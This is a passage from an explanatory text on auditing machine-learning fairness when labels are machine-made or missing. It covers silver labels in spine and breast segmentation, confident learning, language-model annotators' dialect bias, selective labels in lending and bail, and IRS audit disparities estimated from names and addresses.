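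### A spine model that agrees too well with its labels

Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, found that silver labels can mislead an auditor in nearly the opposite way. They used CSpineSeg, where the task is to outline the vertebrae and discs of the neck. A postdoctoral researcher without medical training drafted the gold labels, and radiologists revised them. A model trained on those gold labels then outlined the remaining scans, producing silver labels that nobody corrected.

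Juni and colleagues trained their own model on 318 gold-labelled and 480 silver-labelled scans, as a developer short of expert labels might. They tested it on 228 other scans, scoring it against whichever label each scan had. They ran 63 statistical tests for differences by sex, race and age, and none was significant.

To test whether the type of label mattered, the researchers needed both gold and silver labels for the same scans, but CSpineSeg provides only one type per scan. They therefore trained a second model on gold labels alone and had it outline the 76 gold-labelled test scans, imitating how the dataset's silver labels were made. They then scored the first model's predictions against both the experts' outlines and the second model's.

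| 76 scans, identical predictions | Scored against gold | Scored against silver |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Gap between best and worst age group (medians) | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard deviation within groups | 5.8 points | 1.4 points |
| P-value for age, corrected for multiple tests | 0.27 | 0.026 |
| Significant tests | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |

The two models had learned from many of the same expert outlines and made similar mistakes. Scoring one against the other measures their agreement, which is a poor guide to either one's accuracy. The dataset's original silver labels seem to inflate the model's score just as much. The model averaged 0.947 on all 228 test scans and 0.897 on the 76 with gold labels, which implies about 0.972 on the other 152.

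All 11 significant results concern age. A significance test compares the gap between groups with the variation within them. Against gold labels, scores varied so much from scan to scan that the age gap was not significant. Against silver labels, the gap was much smaller, but the variation was about a quarter as large, so a difference of 0.6 points between groups that all scored above 0.97 became significant.

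That explanation is incomplete, because the gap shrank roughly in proportion to the variation, from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. Juni and colleagues' test compares the ranks of the scores, and a few badly outlined scans can inflate a standard deviation without changing the ranks much. The jump from 0 to 11 also makes the change look larger than it was. Before correction for the number of tests, the p-value for age was about 0.03 against gold and about 0.003 against silver. After correction, only the silver p-value was below 0.05.

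The age trend is probably real, since patients aged 60 and over had the lowest scores against both sets of labels. Juni and colleagues attribute it to degeneration of the spine and consider it too small to matter clinically. The evidence for their finding of no racial gap is weaker, because only about 20 of the 76 scans came from Black patients.

Silver labels also made the model look fairer on another metric, the ratio of success rates between age groups. No scan scored below 0.8 against silver labels, so the ratio was 1.0, compared with 0.952 against gold labels. An auditor with only silver labels could have reported perfect fairness or a significant age bias, depending on the metric.

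### Telling the two distortions apart

Juni and colleagues call the error in the breast experiment "false magnitude" and the error in their own spine experiment "false confidence". The breast outlines came from a model trained on a small and mostly different set of scans. They were worse for young patients, with errors the audited model did not share, so scoring against them widened the measured gap. The spine outlines were nearly a copy of the audited model's own, which narrowed the measured gap and removed most of the noise around it.

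The average score can help show which error is present. The breast model scored lower against silver (machine-made) labels than against gold (expert) labels, at 0.718 and 0.745, while the spine model scored much higher against silver. Juni and colleagues advise auditors to distrust any set of labels against which a model scores far higher, and far more evenly, than it does against expert labels. This check requires some expert labels. They also recommend that dataset builders mark which labels are machine-made, and that auditors report the size of a gap as well as its statistical significance.

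### Looking for label errors without expert labels

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* offers a method for datasets that have no gold labels. It adapts confident learning, an existing technique for finding mislabelled data, to work pixel by pixel:

1. Divide the images into five parts, train a model on four of them and predict the fifth. Repeat until every pixel has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
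2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives that class among pixels labelled as belonging to it. In the paper's test on faces, the thresholds were about 0.90 for the face and 0.96 for the background.
3. Flag a pixel as a suspected error if the model confidently disagrees with its label, meaning that the probability of the other class exceeds that class's threshold. With these thresholds, the method flags a pixel labelled background if the model gives it a 93% chance of being face, but not if it gives it 85%.

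The thresholds adapt to the model's overall confidence. When the researchers artificially made its predictions far more or less confident, the number of flagged pixels stayed at about 18.9 million.

Two measures summarise the flagged pixels. The label error rate is the number of flagged pixels divided by the number inside the labelled outline, the predicted outline or both, averaged over a group's images. The directional rate uses the same denominator, but its numerator is the number of pixels the label seems to have wrongly included minus the number it seems to have wrongly left out. Suppose a label covers 80 pixels and the model confidently predicts those 80 and 20 more around them. The label error rate is 20/100, or 20%, and the directional rate is −20%, which suggests that the labelled outline is too small. The auditor then compares the two groups' label error rates, usually as a ratio.

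The researchers tested the method on 30,000 face images. They left the men's labels intact and removed a fixed-width band from the edge of a chosen share of the women's labels. They then measured the gap in IoU between men and women twice, once against the altered labels that an auditor would have and once against the originals.

| Share of women's labels shrunk | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
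| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |
| 100% | about 2.6 points | 21.0 points |

When half the women's labels were too small, the model still drew most women's faces at nearly full size, so its output didn't match the shrunken labels and the measured gap was too large. When 75% were too small, the model had learned to draw women's faces smaller. It matched the labels more often, so the measured gap fell even though the true gap tripled. When all the women's labels were too small, the model reproduced the error almost perfectly and looked close to fair. Bernhardt and colleagues had predicted this pattern for chest X-ray classifiers that reproduce doctors' mistakes.

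Confident learning did better than the measured gap at moderate levels of error. The directional rate for women was −6.1% with half the labels shrunk, which correctly indicated that the outlines were too small, but only −2.9% with all of them shrunk.

Biased labels can also make a fairer model look less fair, which could lead a developer to reject it. The researchers built a model that learns how each group's labels are drawn and then outlines everyone's scans in the style of a chosen reference group, here the men. With half the women's labels shrunk, this cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5, but the measured gap rose from 11.5 to 12.0. To use the method, a developer has to know which group's labels are more accurate.

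### When hard images look like bad labels

Confident learning treats a model's confident disagreement with a label as evidence that the label is wrong, but the model may be wrong instead. If one group's images are harder to outline, the method can report more label errors in that group even when that group's labels are perfect.

In a test on microscope images of cells, the researchers tinted some of the images to create an artificial second group. When the labels were equally good for both groups, the method estimated an error rate of 7.6% for the untinted cells and 10.2% for the tinted ones. The researchers then replaced the outlines of all the tinted cells with looser ones, about 4% larger, and the estimates became 8.1% and 10.0%. The method reported a difference when there was no label bias, and a smaller difference when there was.

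On a collection of skin photographs, the estimated label error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered any labels. Darker skin may have worse labels in that collection, or its lesions may be harder to outline because they contrast less with the skin around them. Confident learning can't separate these explanations. It would probably also flag more errors among young patients in the breast scans, because the model did worse on their tumours even when it was trained and tested on expert labels.

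The method can also miss label bias that affects both groups. In one simulation, 85% of women's labels and 65% of men's came from imaginary annotators who drew outlines too small. The true gap between the groups was 8.9 points and the measured gap was 0.7, but the ratio of estimated error rates was 0.98, which suggests no bias.

A modest number of verified labels resolves much of this uncertainty. In a smaller version of the face experiment, the researchers trained a model further on images with clean labels (the paper gives the number as both 200 and 1,000). The true gap fell from 10.7 points to 0.5, while the measured gap fell only from 11.9 to 11.6.

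### Language models as labellers of text

Auditors of text classifiers face a similar problem because researchers increasingly get labels from language models instead of people. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models 20 short messages, each written with the same content in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Eighteen of the models labelled the African American version toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was about 9 percentage points.

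Törnberg did not audit a classifier, but we can infer the likely effect on an audit from the confusion matrix. If a toxicity classifier wrongly flags the same harmless messages as the language model that labelled them, the auditor counts those flags as correct, and the measured dialect gap in false positive rates (FPRs) shrinks or disappears. A classifier that rightly passes those messages would appear to miss toxic content in African American Vernacular English, so its measured false negative rate (FNR) would be too high.

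The size of the bias depends heavily on the texts. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people as hateful, and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the researchers held the wording constant, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points, so much of the original gap came from which sentences the benchmark contained. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared models' labels with those of individual human raters. In two of three datasets, the rate of disagreement did not depend on the rater's demographic group. In the third, the model disagreed with Black raters 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. These are the demographic groups of the raters, not of the people who wrote the texts.

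*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends checking a language model's labels against a gold sample before using them. Törnberg warns that the small samples researchers normally use are unlikely to reveal biases tied to dialect or names. An auditor can also use a random sample to correct the estimate. In the method from *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), people label a randomly chosen share of the items, between 5% and 15% in the experiments. The estimates remained valid even when the language models were biased or made the same mistakes, though people had to check more items when the labels were worse. An auditor could apply this method to each group separately, but the results would reflect human raters' judgments, including any bias they have against a dialect.

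## Credit and bail models whose outcomes are known only for people approved or released

Every scan and message had a machine-made label, though the labels were often wrong. A lender has no labels for the applicants it refused, and a court has none for the defendants it detained, who had no chance to miss a hearing. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data in such cases come from the decisions the new system is supposed to improve.

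Suppose a lender wants to replace its loan officers with a classifier that flags likely defaulters, and tests the classifier on past applicants from two groups, C and D.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved and repaid (flagged by the classifier) | 540 (54) | 810 (81) |
| Approved and defaulted (flagged) | 60 (36) | 90 (54) |
| Refused (flagged) | 400 (200) | 100 (50) |

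Among approved applicants, the classifier has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 40% in both groups, so equalized odds appears to hold. But these rates leave out the 40% of group C and 10% of group D who were not approved.

If the classifier had chosen whom to approve, it would have flagged none of the approved applicants, and there would be nothing to compare. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap between groups among accepted applicants is always zero for equality of opportunity, the criterion that equally qualified people should have the same chance of acceptance in every group. For two other criteria that depend on outcomes, the paper shows that the gap can be zero among accepted applicants but large in the whole population.

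### Fair to the approved, unfair to everyone

Developers often adjust a model until its error rates match across groups. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, explain why this can fail when outcomes are known only for approved applicants. Suppose a score estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender has demanded higher scores from group C than from group D. The good payers it approved in C then have higher scores than good payers in C generally do. A developer who wants to approve 90% of good payers in each group will set each group's cut-off at the score that 90% of its approved good payers exceed. In C that cut-off is too high and rejects many more than 10% of all the good payers who apply.

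If the cut-offs give equal FPRs among the approved, the gap that remains among all applicants is

(true FPR − measured FPR) in C − (true FPR − measured FPR) in D.

If the FPR rises from 10% to 25% in C and from 10% to 15% in D, the supposedly fair model has a ten-point gap. Kallus and Zhou prove that the remaining unfairness hurts the group the lender treated more harshly, provided that the rise is larger in that group at the cut-offs in use. If the lender was equally strict with both groups, the rises may be equal and leave no gap. In a simulated loan market, the adjusted model disadvantaged the underprivileged group whenever the developer aimed to approve between 58% and 95% of good payers.

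Kallus and Zhou's real example is stop, question and frisk, a New York programme under which police could briefly detain, question and search people they reasonably suspected of a crime. Officers recorded most stops on a form that, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), includes the place, the outcome and the person's race, age and sex. They recorded nothing about people they did not stop. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on these records to predict whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon had one, and imagined police using it to choose whom to stop. They adjusted one version to flag innocent people at the same rate in every racial group and another to satisfy equalized odds in full. They then reweighted the stops to match the city's population by precinct and race.

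| Innocent people flagged | First adjustment, recorded stops | First adjustment, whole city | Equalized odds, recorded stops | Equalized odds, whole city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

Both models treat innocent people of every group equally in the police records, but not in the city. The equalized-odds model misses 20% of the people carrying weapons in every group in the records, but in the city it also treats these people unequally, missing 22% of those who are white and 12% of those who are white Hispanic.

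The city figures rest on the assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police did not stop resemble those they did, even in the 30 or so recorded details such as the reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe, since officers presumably passed over most people because they saw no reason for suspicion. The experiment shows that a different mix of precincts and races is enough to break the parity, but it gives only a weak estimate of whom the model would flag on the street.

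### The range without any assumptions

An auditor who refuses to guess about the refused applicants can still calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. In group C, let a be the number of flagged refused applicants who would have repaid, and b the number of unflagged ones. Then

FPR = (54 + a) / (540 + a + b),

where a and b can each be anything from 0 to 200. The FPR is lowest if all the flagged ones would have defaulted and all the others repaid (a = 0, b = 200), which gives 54/740, or 7.3%. It is highest in the opposite case, at 254/740, or 34.3%. The FNR runs from 9.2% to 86.2% between the same two extremes, because the classifier is right about every refused applicant in the first and wrong about every one in the second.

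Group D's FPR lies between 9.4% and 15.2%, so the true gap between the groups could be anywhere from 8 points in C's favour to 25 points against it. C's range is much wider because the lender refused more of C's applicants. The data are therefore less informative about the group with more reason to suspect discrimination.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long dealt with this problem by imputing, or filling in, the missing outcomes, a practice they call reject inference. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, describe a version that fits a model of default to the approved applicants and applies it to the refused ones:

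imputed outcome = recorded outcome if approved, m(x) if refused,

where m(x) is the predicted chance of default for someone with characteristics x. The method assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics.

This example uses the classifier's flag as the only characteristic. In both groups, 60% of approved applicants with a flag repaid, as did 95.3% of those without one. Applying these rates to the refused applicants in C adds 120 flagged good payers and 191 unflagged ones, for an FPR of 174/851, or 20.5%. The same calculation gives 12.5% in D. The classifier looked fair on approved applicants but wrongly flags good payers more often in C, even though the assumption rules out any hidden difference between approved and refused applicants. The officers had refused most of the people in C whom the classifier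 would flag, so few of its false positives were among the approved applicants.

Inverse propensity weighting instead gives each approved applicant a weight of 1/π(x), where π(x) is the chance of approval for people with characteristics x:

FPR = total weight of flagged good payers / total weight of all good payers.

In C, the lender approved 90 of the 290 applicants with a flag and 510 of the 710 without, so the weights are 3.2 and 1.4. The FPR is again 20.5%. The two methods agree exactly here because there is only one yes-or-no characteristic. With many characteristics, imputation needs a good model of default, while weighting needs a good model of approval. Kallus and Zhou used weighting for the city figures and capped their weights at 10. The cap keeps a few records from dominating the result but leaves some of the bias uncorrected.

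A doubly robust estimate combines the two models. For each applicant it calculates

m(x) + (D/π(x)) × (Y − m(x)),

where D is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for refused ones, and Y is the recorded outcome. The first term is the imputed risk, and the second uses the approved applicants to correct it. Suppose m(x) wrongly puts the risk for flagged applicants in C at 20%, when 40% of the approved ones defaulted. The correction then averages 20 points and brings the estimate back to 40%. If m(x) is right but π(x) is wrong, the corrections average zero and the bad weights do no harm. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, show that the leftover error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate.

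All three methods fail if the decision depended on something that predicts default and is missing from the data. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give interviews, documents and unlogged history as examples of such "soft information". Applicants' own choices also affect which outcomes are known. Rambachan and colleagues note that people may decline a loan because a competitor has offered them credit, which is evidence about their risk. Neither imputation nor weighting can help with kinds of applicants who had no chance of approval.

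Even equal imputation errors can create a false gap between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, for the share of each group able to repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀),

where r is a group's refusal rate and e is the average amount by which the imputation overestimates repayment among its refused applicants. If it overestimates by ten points in both C and D, the measured gap is off by 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or three points, in C's favour.

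Sometimes refused applicants have a related outcome on record, such as a default on a credit card from another lender. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use this outcome as a proxy if it matches the true outcome equally often among approved and refused applicants. Suppose the two match for 90% of approved applicants, and 30% of refused applicants defaulted on a card. Then between 20% and 40% of refused applicants would have defaulted on the loan. But being refused a loan may cause someone to fall behind on a card, and the proxy could then match less often among refused applicants.

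### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When cases are assigned to judges at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' records include outcomes for the kind of people strict judges detain. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), used this to compare a model with human decisions. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 70%. The auditor takes the people the lenient judge released and has the model detain those it rates riskiest until only 70% of that judge's original caseload is free. The auditor then compares how many of those still free missed court or committed a new offence with the strict judge's figure. These outcomes are all on record because the judges released everyone in both groups.

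The model in this test can only add detentions to those of the lenient judge, so the result measures the judge and model together. A model working alone might release people whom even the lenient judge detained, and their outcomes are unknown. Rambachan and colleagues describe the estimates from both papers as a single point within the range consistent with the data. Kallus and Zhou add that Lakkaraju and colleagues did not examine whether the resulting decisions were fair.

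Random assignment also narrows the range for error rates by group. For people with given characteristics, and for each decision-maker,

share approved who defaulted ≤ true default rate ≤ share approved who defaulted + share refused.

The decision-makers have similar caseloads, so the true rate is the same for each of them. The auditor can therefore use the highest of their lower limits on that rate and the lowest of their upper limits.

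Suppose the figures for group C came from a strict loan officer, and a lenient colleague was randomly assigned another 1,000 applicants from C. The colleague approved 900, of whom 775 repaid, including 138 whom the classifier had flagged. Of the 100 refused, 60 were flagged. Leaving sampling error aside, the FPR in C must then lie between 138/815 (16.9%) and 198/835 (23.7%), depending on which of the refused applicants would have repaid. This whole range is above the 9.4% to 15.2% for group D, so the auditor can conclude that the classifier treats good payers in C worse, without assuming anything about why officers refuse people. The officer must be lenient towards group C, not just overall. One who approves nearly everyone in D but few people in C would have a high overall approval rate and would barely narrow C's range.

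Many studies of judges go further and assume that a judge who is stricter overall is stricter with every kind of person, at least on average. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented counterexample. One judge finds 59% of people liable and another 51%, but the first finds only 5% of careful people liable, against 45% for the second, because the first is better at telling careful people from negligent ones. The limits above don't depend on this assumption.

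### Limiting how different the refused can be

Where cases do not reach decision-makers at random, an auditor can assume that refused applicants differ from approved ones, but only by so much. Rambachan and colleagues express this as

m(x) ≤ default rate among refused applicants with characteristics x ≤ Γ × m(x),

where m(x) is again the default rate among approved applicants with the same characteristics. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden difference, and the result is the same as with imputation. The general version also lets refused applicants be safer than approved ones. Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar check on their bail model, varying how often detained defendants would have missed court compared with released ones.

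With Γ at 2, between 40% and 80% of the refused applicants with a flag would have defaulted, and between 4.7% and 9.4% of those without one. The FPR then lies between 12.2% and 20.7% in C and between 10.5% and 12.5% in D. The measured 10% is outside both ranges. The ranges first touch when Γ reaches about 1.96, so the two groups' FPRs can be equal only if refused applicants were nearly twice as likely to default as similar approved ones.

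Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia received between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers trained a credit score on funded loans and compared its mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, for applicants above and below the median income. With Γ at 1, the error was 0.136 for the higher-income half and 0.169 for the lower-income half. The two groups' error ranges did not overlap until Γ reached 1.69.

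The AUC, which measures how well the score ranks applicants, barely differed between the two groups. With Γ at 1, it was 0.603 for the richer half and 0.616 for the poorer half, and the ranges already overlapped almost completely at 1.25. The squared errors are strangely large for such a rare outcome. If 2% of people default, a score that gave everyone a risk of 2% would have an average squared error of about 0.02. The score may therefore have greatly overestimated risk, especially for poorer applicants, while ranking applicants about equally well in both halves, though not very well in either.

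The choice of Γ affects individual applicants as well as the audit. The researchers built a second score that allowed for a Γ of up to 2. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching to this score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants. Like the share of hidden recidivists in the COMPAS analysis, Γ has to come from outside the data. A bank might base it on what it knows about its officers and competitors, but one reasonable auditor could still choose 1.3 and another 2.

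### Equally accurate models with different disparities

An audit of one model doesn't show whether its disparities were avoidable. Many models can predict about equally well overall and still disagree about individuals, so their disparities between groups may differ too. Coston and colleagues developed an algorithm that searches the models whose average error is within a chosen margin of an existing model's and finds those with the smallest and largest disparities. The search is relevant to US discrimination law, where an employer may defend a practice with a disparate impact as a business necessity, but loses if an alternative would serve its interests with less discriminatory effect.

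They tried the search on 7,414 Commonwealth Bank applications from people new to the bank. Applicants from disadvantaged areas made up 21.7% of the total but 19.7% of those funded. Because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have defaulted, the researchers simulated both the funding decisions and the defaults, using models fitted to a fifth of the data. When they imputed outcomes for the refused, the search found models with smaller gaps in average predicted risk between areas and about the same accuracy. Testing only on funded applicants made the gaps look too small for every method, and overstated the accuracy of models trained only on funded applicants. An auditor can avoid understating the gaps by including the refused applications, which the bank has on file. The simulated funding decisions used no hidden information, so imputation was bound to do well.

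For COMPAS, the researchers searched among logistic regressions that used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences, and kept those with an average error within 1% of COMPAS's. The table gives the average score for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Smallest gap among the models | Largest gap among the models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
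| All defendants | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Re-arrested | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Not re-arrested | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS has a larger gap than any of these models on all three measures. At least one model of similar accuracy gives Black defendants lower scores on average. Coston and colleagues conclude that COMPAS would fail a test of business necessity. That seems right for predicting re-arrest, although arrests are a faulty record of offences. None of the models closed the gap among people with the same outcome, but a model that used more information than age and prior offences might.

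This audit did not correct for selective labels because ProPublica's data include neither the characteristics nor the outcomes of defendants who stayed in jail, so their outcomes could not be imputed. If judges detained riskier people in one group than in the other, including those defendants could change both the models' accuracy and the gaps between groups among people with the same outcome.

Liu and colleagues, in a draft from October 2026, work out when an auditor who knows nothing about the missing outcomes can still prove that a better model exists. They call a model efficient if no alternative improves its accuracy for one group, or its fairness, without making another of these measures worse. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by demographic parity. They prove that the auditor has to check only one way of filling in the missing outcomes,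 the one most favorable to the existing model, in which it is right about every refused applicant. For the classifier above, this is the case that gave C an FPR of 7.3%.

This is because an alternative model can then do worse than the existing one only on the refused applicants. Suppose it makes 30 fewer mistakes than the existing model among C's approved applicants and decides differently about 20 of the refused. At worst, all 20 changes are mistakes, which still leaves ten fewer mistakes overall. If an alternative makes fewer mistakes for both groups even in this worst case, and its gap in selection rates is no larger, it is better whatever the refused applicants would have done. Liu and colleagues also give a formula for the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement. Their theorem excludes data in which some kinds of applicant have no recorded outcomes, or only one kind of recorded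 outcome, and that may rule out many lenders with firm rules about whom to refuse.

The draft also includes a statistical test for whether a better model exists, but the test requires the same assumption as weighting, that the recorded characteristics account for whose outcomes are known. The corresponding test for the assumption-free case is still in progress, and the draft contains no results from real data.

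### When lending changes the borrowers

A lender's decisions also affect who applies next year, because people who repay a loan build up a better credit history. Valdrighi and colleagues studied this in a simulated market where applicants have a credit score from 1 to 10. The score rises by one when they repay a loan, falls by one when they default, and stays the same when the lender refuses them. Their algorithm imputes the missing outcomes. It also approves some riskier applicants so that the approved and refused groups stay similar enough for its predictions to remain reliable.

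The lender in the simulation aimed to approve creditworthy people in both groups at rates within five percentage points of each other. Three existing fairness algorithms, which could measure the gap only among approved applicants, ended with true gaps of 30 to 41 points. An algorithm that ignored fairness had a gap of 38. The new algorithm cut the gap to between 3 and 5 points (the paper gives both figures), about as low as an algorithm that had every applicant's true outcome. But the lender, starting with a fund of 1,000, finished with 1,246 under the new algorithm, compared with 1,625 when it ignored fairness.

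Results in the other two simulations were less striking. In one based on COMPAS data, the gap in the accuracy of bail decisions fell from 9 points to 5. In the other, based on a Brazilian school exam, the gap in the share of students able to pass fell from 15 points to 12, and no algorithm reached the 5-point target. In all three simulations, each person's chances depended only on recorded characteristics, so none tests what happens when a decision-maker knows something that isn't in the data.

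The algorithm learns by sometimes approving people it would otherwise refuse. Rateike and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind could treat the same person very differently from one round to the next, and they use the data on refused applicants to make decisions more stable. Extra approvals can also harm the people who receive them. In the simulated market, an applicant who gets a loan and defaults ends up with a lower score than one the lender refused.

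## Tax audits where race was never recorded

Lenders and courts lack outcomes for the people they refuse or detain. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a similar problem, since it usually learns whether a tax return is accurate only by auditing it. It also doesn't know taxpayers' race, because tax returns don't ask for it and the IRS doesn't link returns to the records of agencies that do. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin note in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) that the law often prohibits collecting such data, to prevent direct discrimination.

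Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated race from names and addresses, and used audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to fill in the missing outcomes. The team, which included IRS and Treasury economists, studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. The gap in audit rates was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, compared with an overall audit rate of about 0.5%. Results for four other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

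### How the IRS chooses returns

Most of the gap is among returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers paid through the tax system. The IRS audited 1.44% of these returns and 0.31% of the rest. An automated programme called the Dependent Database, which uses rules and risk scores, flagged about three quarters of the audited EITC returns. It looks mainly for people who were not entitled to the credits they claimed, for example because a child did not live with them. The IRS conducts 94% of EITC audits by post, and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time.

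The IRS does not use race or place of residence as an input when it selects tax returns to audit. Black taxpayers claim the earned income tax credit (EITC) more often, but in the researchers' main calculation this accounts for only about a fifth of the overall gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. About 70% to 73% of the gap arose among EITC claimants, where the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. Other ways of dividing up the gap put the share arising among EITC claimants between 32% and 83%.

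### Estimating race from a name and an address

The method applies Bayes' rule to a taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood:

odds of being Black = odds in the population × ratio for first name × ratio for surname × ratio for neighbourhood,

where each ratio is how many times as common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people as among everyone else. Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, which is odds of 0.136. If someone's first name is three times as common among Black people and their surname four times, the odds rise to 1.64, a probability of 62%. A neighbourhood with a ratio of five raises the probability to 89%, and one with a ratio of a fifth lowers it to 25%.

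Multiplying the ratios is valid only if names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. Elzayn and colleagues think this assumption is probably false, partly because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. The estimates were still fairly well calibrated when the team compared them with self-reported race.

### Why the likeliest group is a poor guess

An obvious next step is to assign each person to their most likely group and compare audit rates. Random errors in these guesses would shrink the measured gap, but the errors are rarely random. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented example with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The rich one is 70% group a and 30% group b, and the poor one is the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true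 approval rates are 70% for a and 30% for b, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds a gap of 100 points, because every member of b mistaken for a got a loan and no member of a mistaken for b did.

The measured gap in audit rates also depends on how sure the auditor wants to be before assigning someone to a group. Elzayn and colleagues publish audit rates for 20 bands of estimated race probability, which let us test this on the tax data. With a cut-off of 50%, the gap is about 1.07 percentage points. If the auditor keeps only people with at least a 90% chance of being in one group or the other, which drops 19% of taxpayers, the gap is about 1.50 points.

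### Two estimates on either side of the truth

Elzayn and colleagues avoid assigning anyone to a group. Let b be a taxpayer's estimated probability of being Black, and let Y be 1 if the IRS audited them and 0 otherwise. The probabilistic estimator counts each taxpayer as partly Black and partly not:

Dₚ = ΣbY/Σb − Σ(1 − b)Y/Σ(1 − b).

The linear estimator, Dₗ, is the slope of a straight line fitted to audit rates against b, the estimated probability that a taxpayer is Black. This slope is the predicted difference in audit rate between taxpayers who are certainly Black (b = 1) and those who are certainly not (b = 0).

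In this invented example, the researcher knows only the racial make-up of each neighbourhood and its overall audit rate.

| Neighbourhood | Black taxpayers (audited) | Other taxpayers (audited) | Overall audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 (32) | 200 (4) | 3.6% |
| South | 200 (6) | 800 (8) | 1.4% |

The true audit rates are 3.8% for Black taxpayers and 1.2% for others, a gap of 2.6 points. The probabilistic estimator gives rates of 3.16% and 1.84%, a gap of 1.32 points. The linear estimator divides the 2.2-point difference between the neighbourhoods' audit rates by the 0.6 difference in b, which gives a gap of 3.67 points. The true gap lies between the two estimates.

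To see when this happens, let B be 1 for Black taxpayers and 0 for others, and let D be the true gap. If b is calibrated, so that 30% of the people with a b of 0.3 are Black, then in a large sample

D = Cov(Y, B)/Var(B), Dₚ = Cov(Y, b)/Var(B), Dₗ = Cov(Y, b)/Var(b).

Any covariance is the sum of an average covariance within groups and a covariance between the groups' averages. Splitting Cov(Y, B) by the value of b, and Cov(Y, b) by race, gives

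Cov(Y, B) = E[Cov(Y, B | b)] + Cov(Y, b)

Cov(Y, b) = E[Cov(Y, b | B)] + D × Var(b).

Dividing the first equation by Var(B) and the second by Var(b), and rearranging, gives the error of each estimator:

Dₚ = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)]/Var(B)

Dₗ = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)]/Var(b).

The probabilistic estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black (b). This is plausible because names and addresses don't fully capture racial differences in family structure, which affects EITC audits. The linear estimate is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher b face more audits. This is also plausible, because some research finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

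If only one condition holds, both estimates can be too high or both too low. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the lender slightly favours group b within each neighbourhood but approves far more people in the rich one. The true gap is 10 points in favour of group a. The probabilistic estimator gives 18 points, and the linear estimator gives an impossible 115.

The ratio of the two estimates, Var(b)/Var(B), depends only on how well b predicts race. Across all taxpayers, it is 0.60. When the team estimated race from neighbourhood alone, the ratio fell to 0.40 and the range widened to 0.70–1.74 points.

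### Checking the conditions on voters' records

North Carolina's voter registration records include self-reported race. The team matched these records by name and address to about 47% of the state's taxpayers, and used roughly 1.6 million of the matched returns for the main check. Both covariances were positive among all taxpayers and among EITC claimants (p < 0.01).

The team also corrected the calibration of b with the same records and compared the resulting estimates with the actual gap, in percentage points:

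| North Carolina sample | Probabilistic estimate | Actual gap | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
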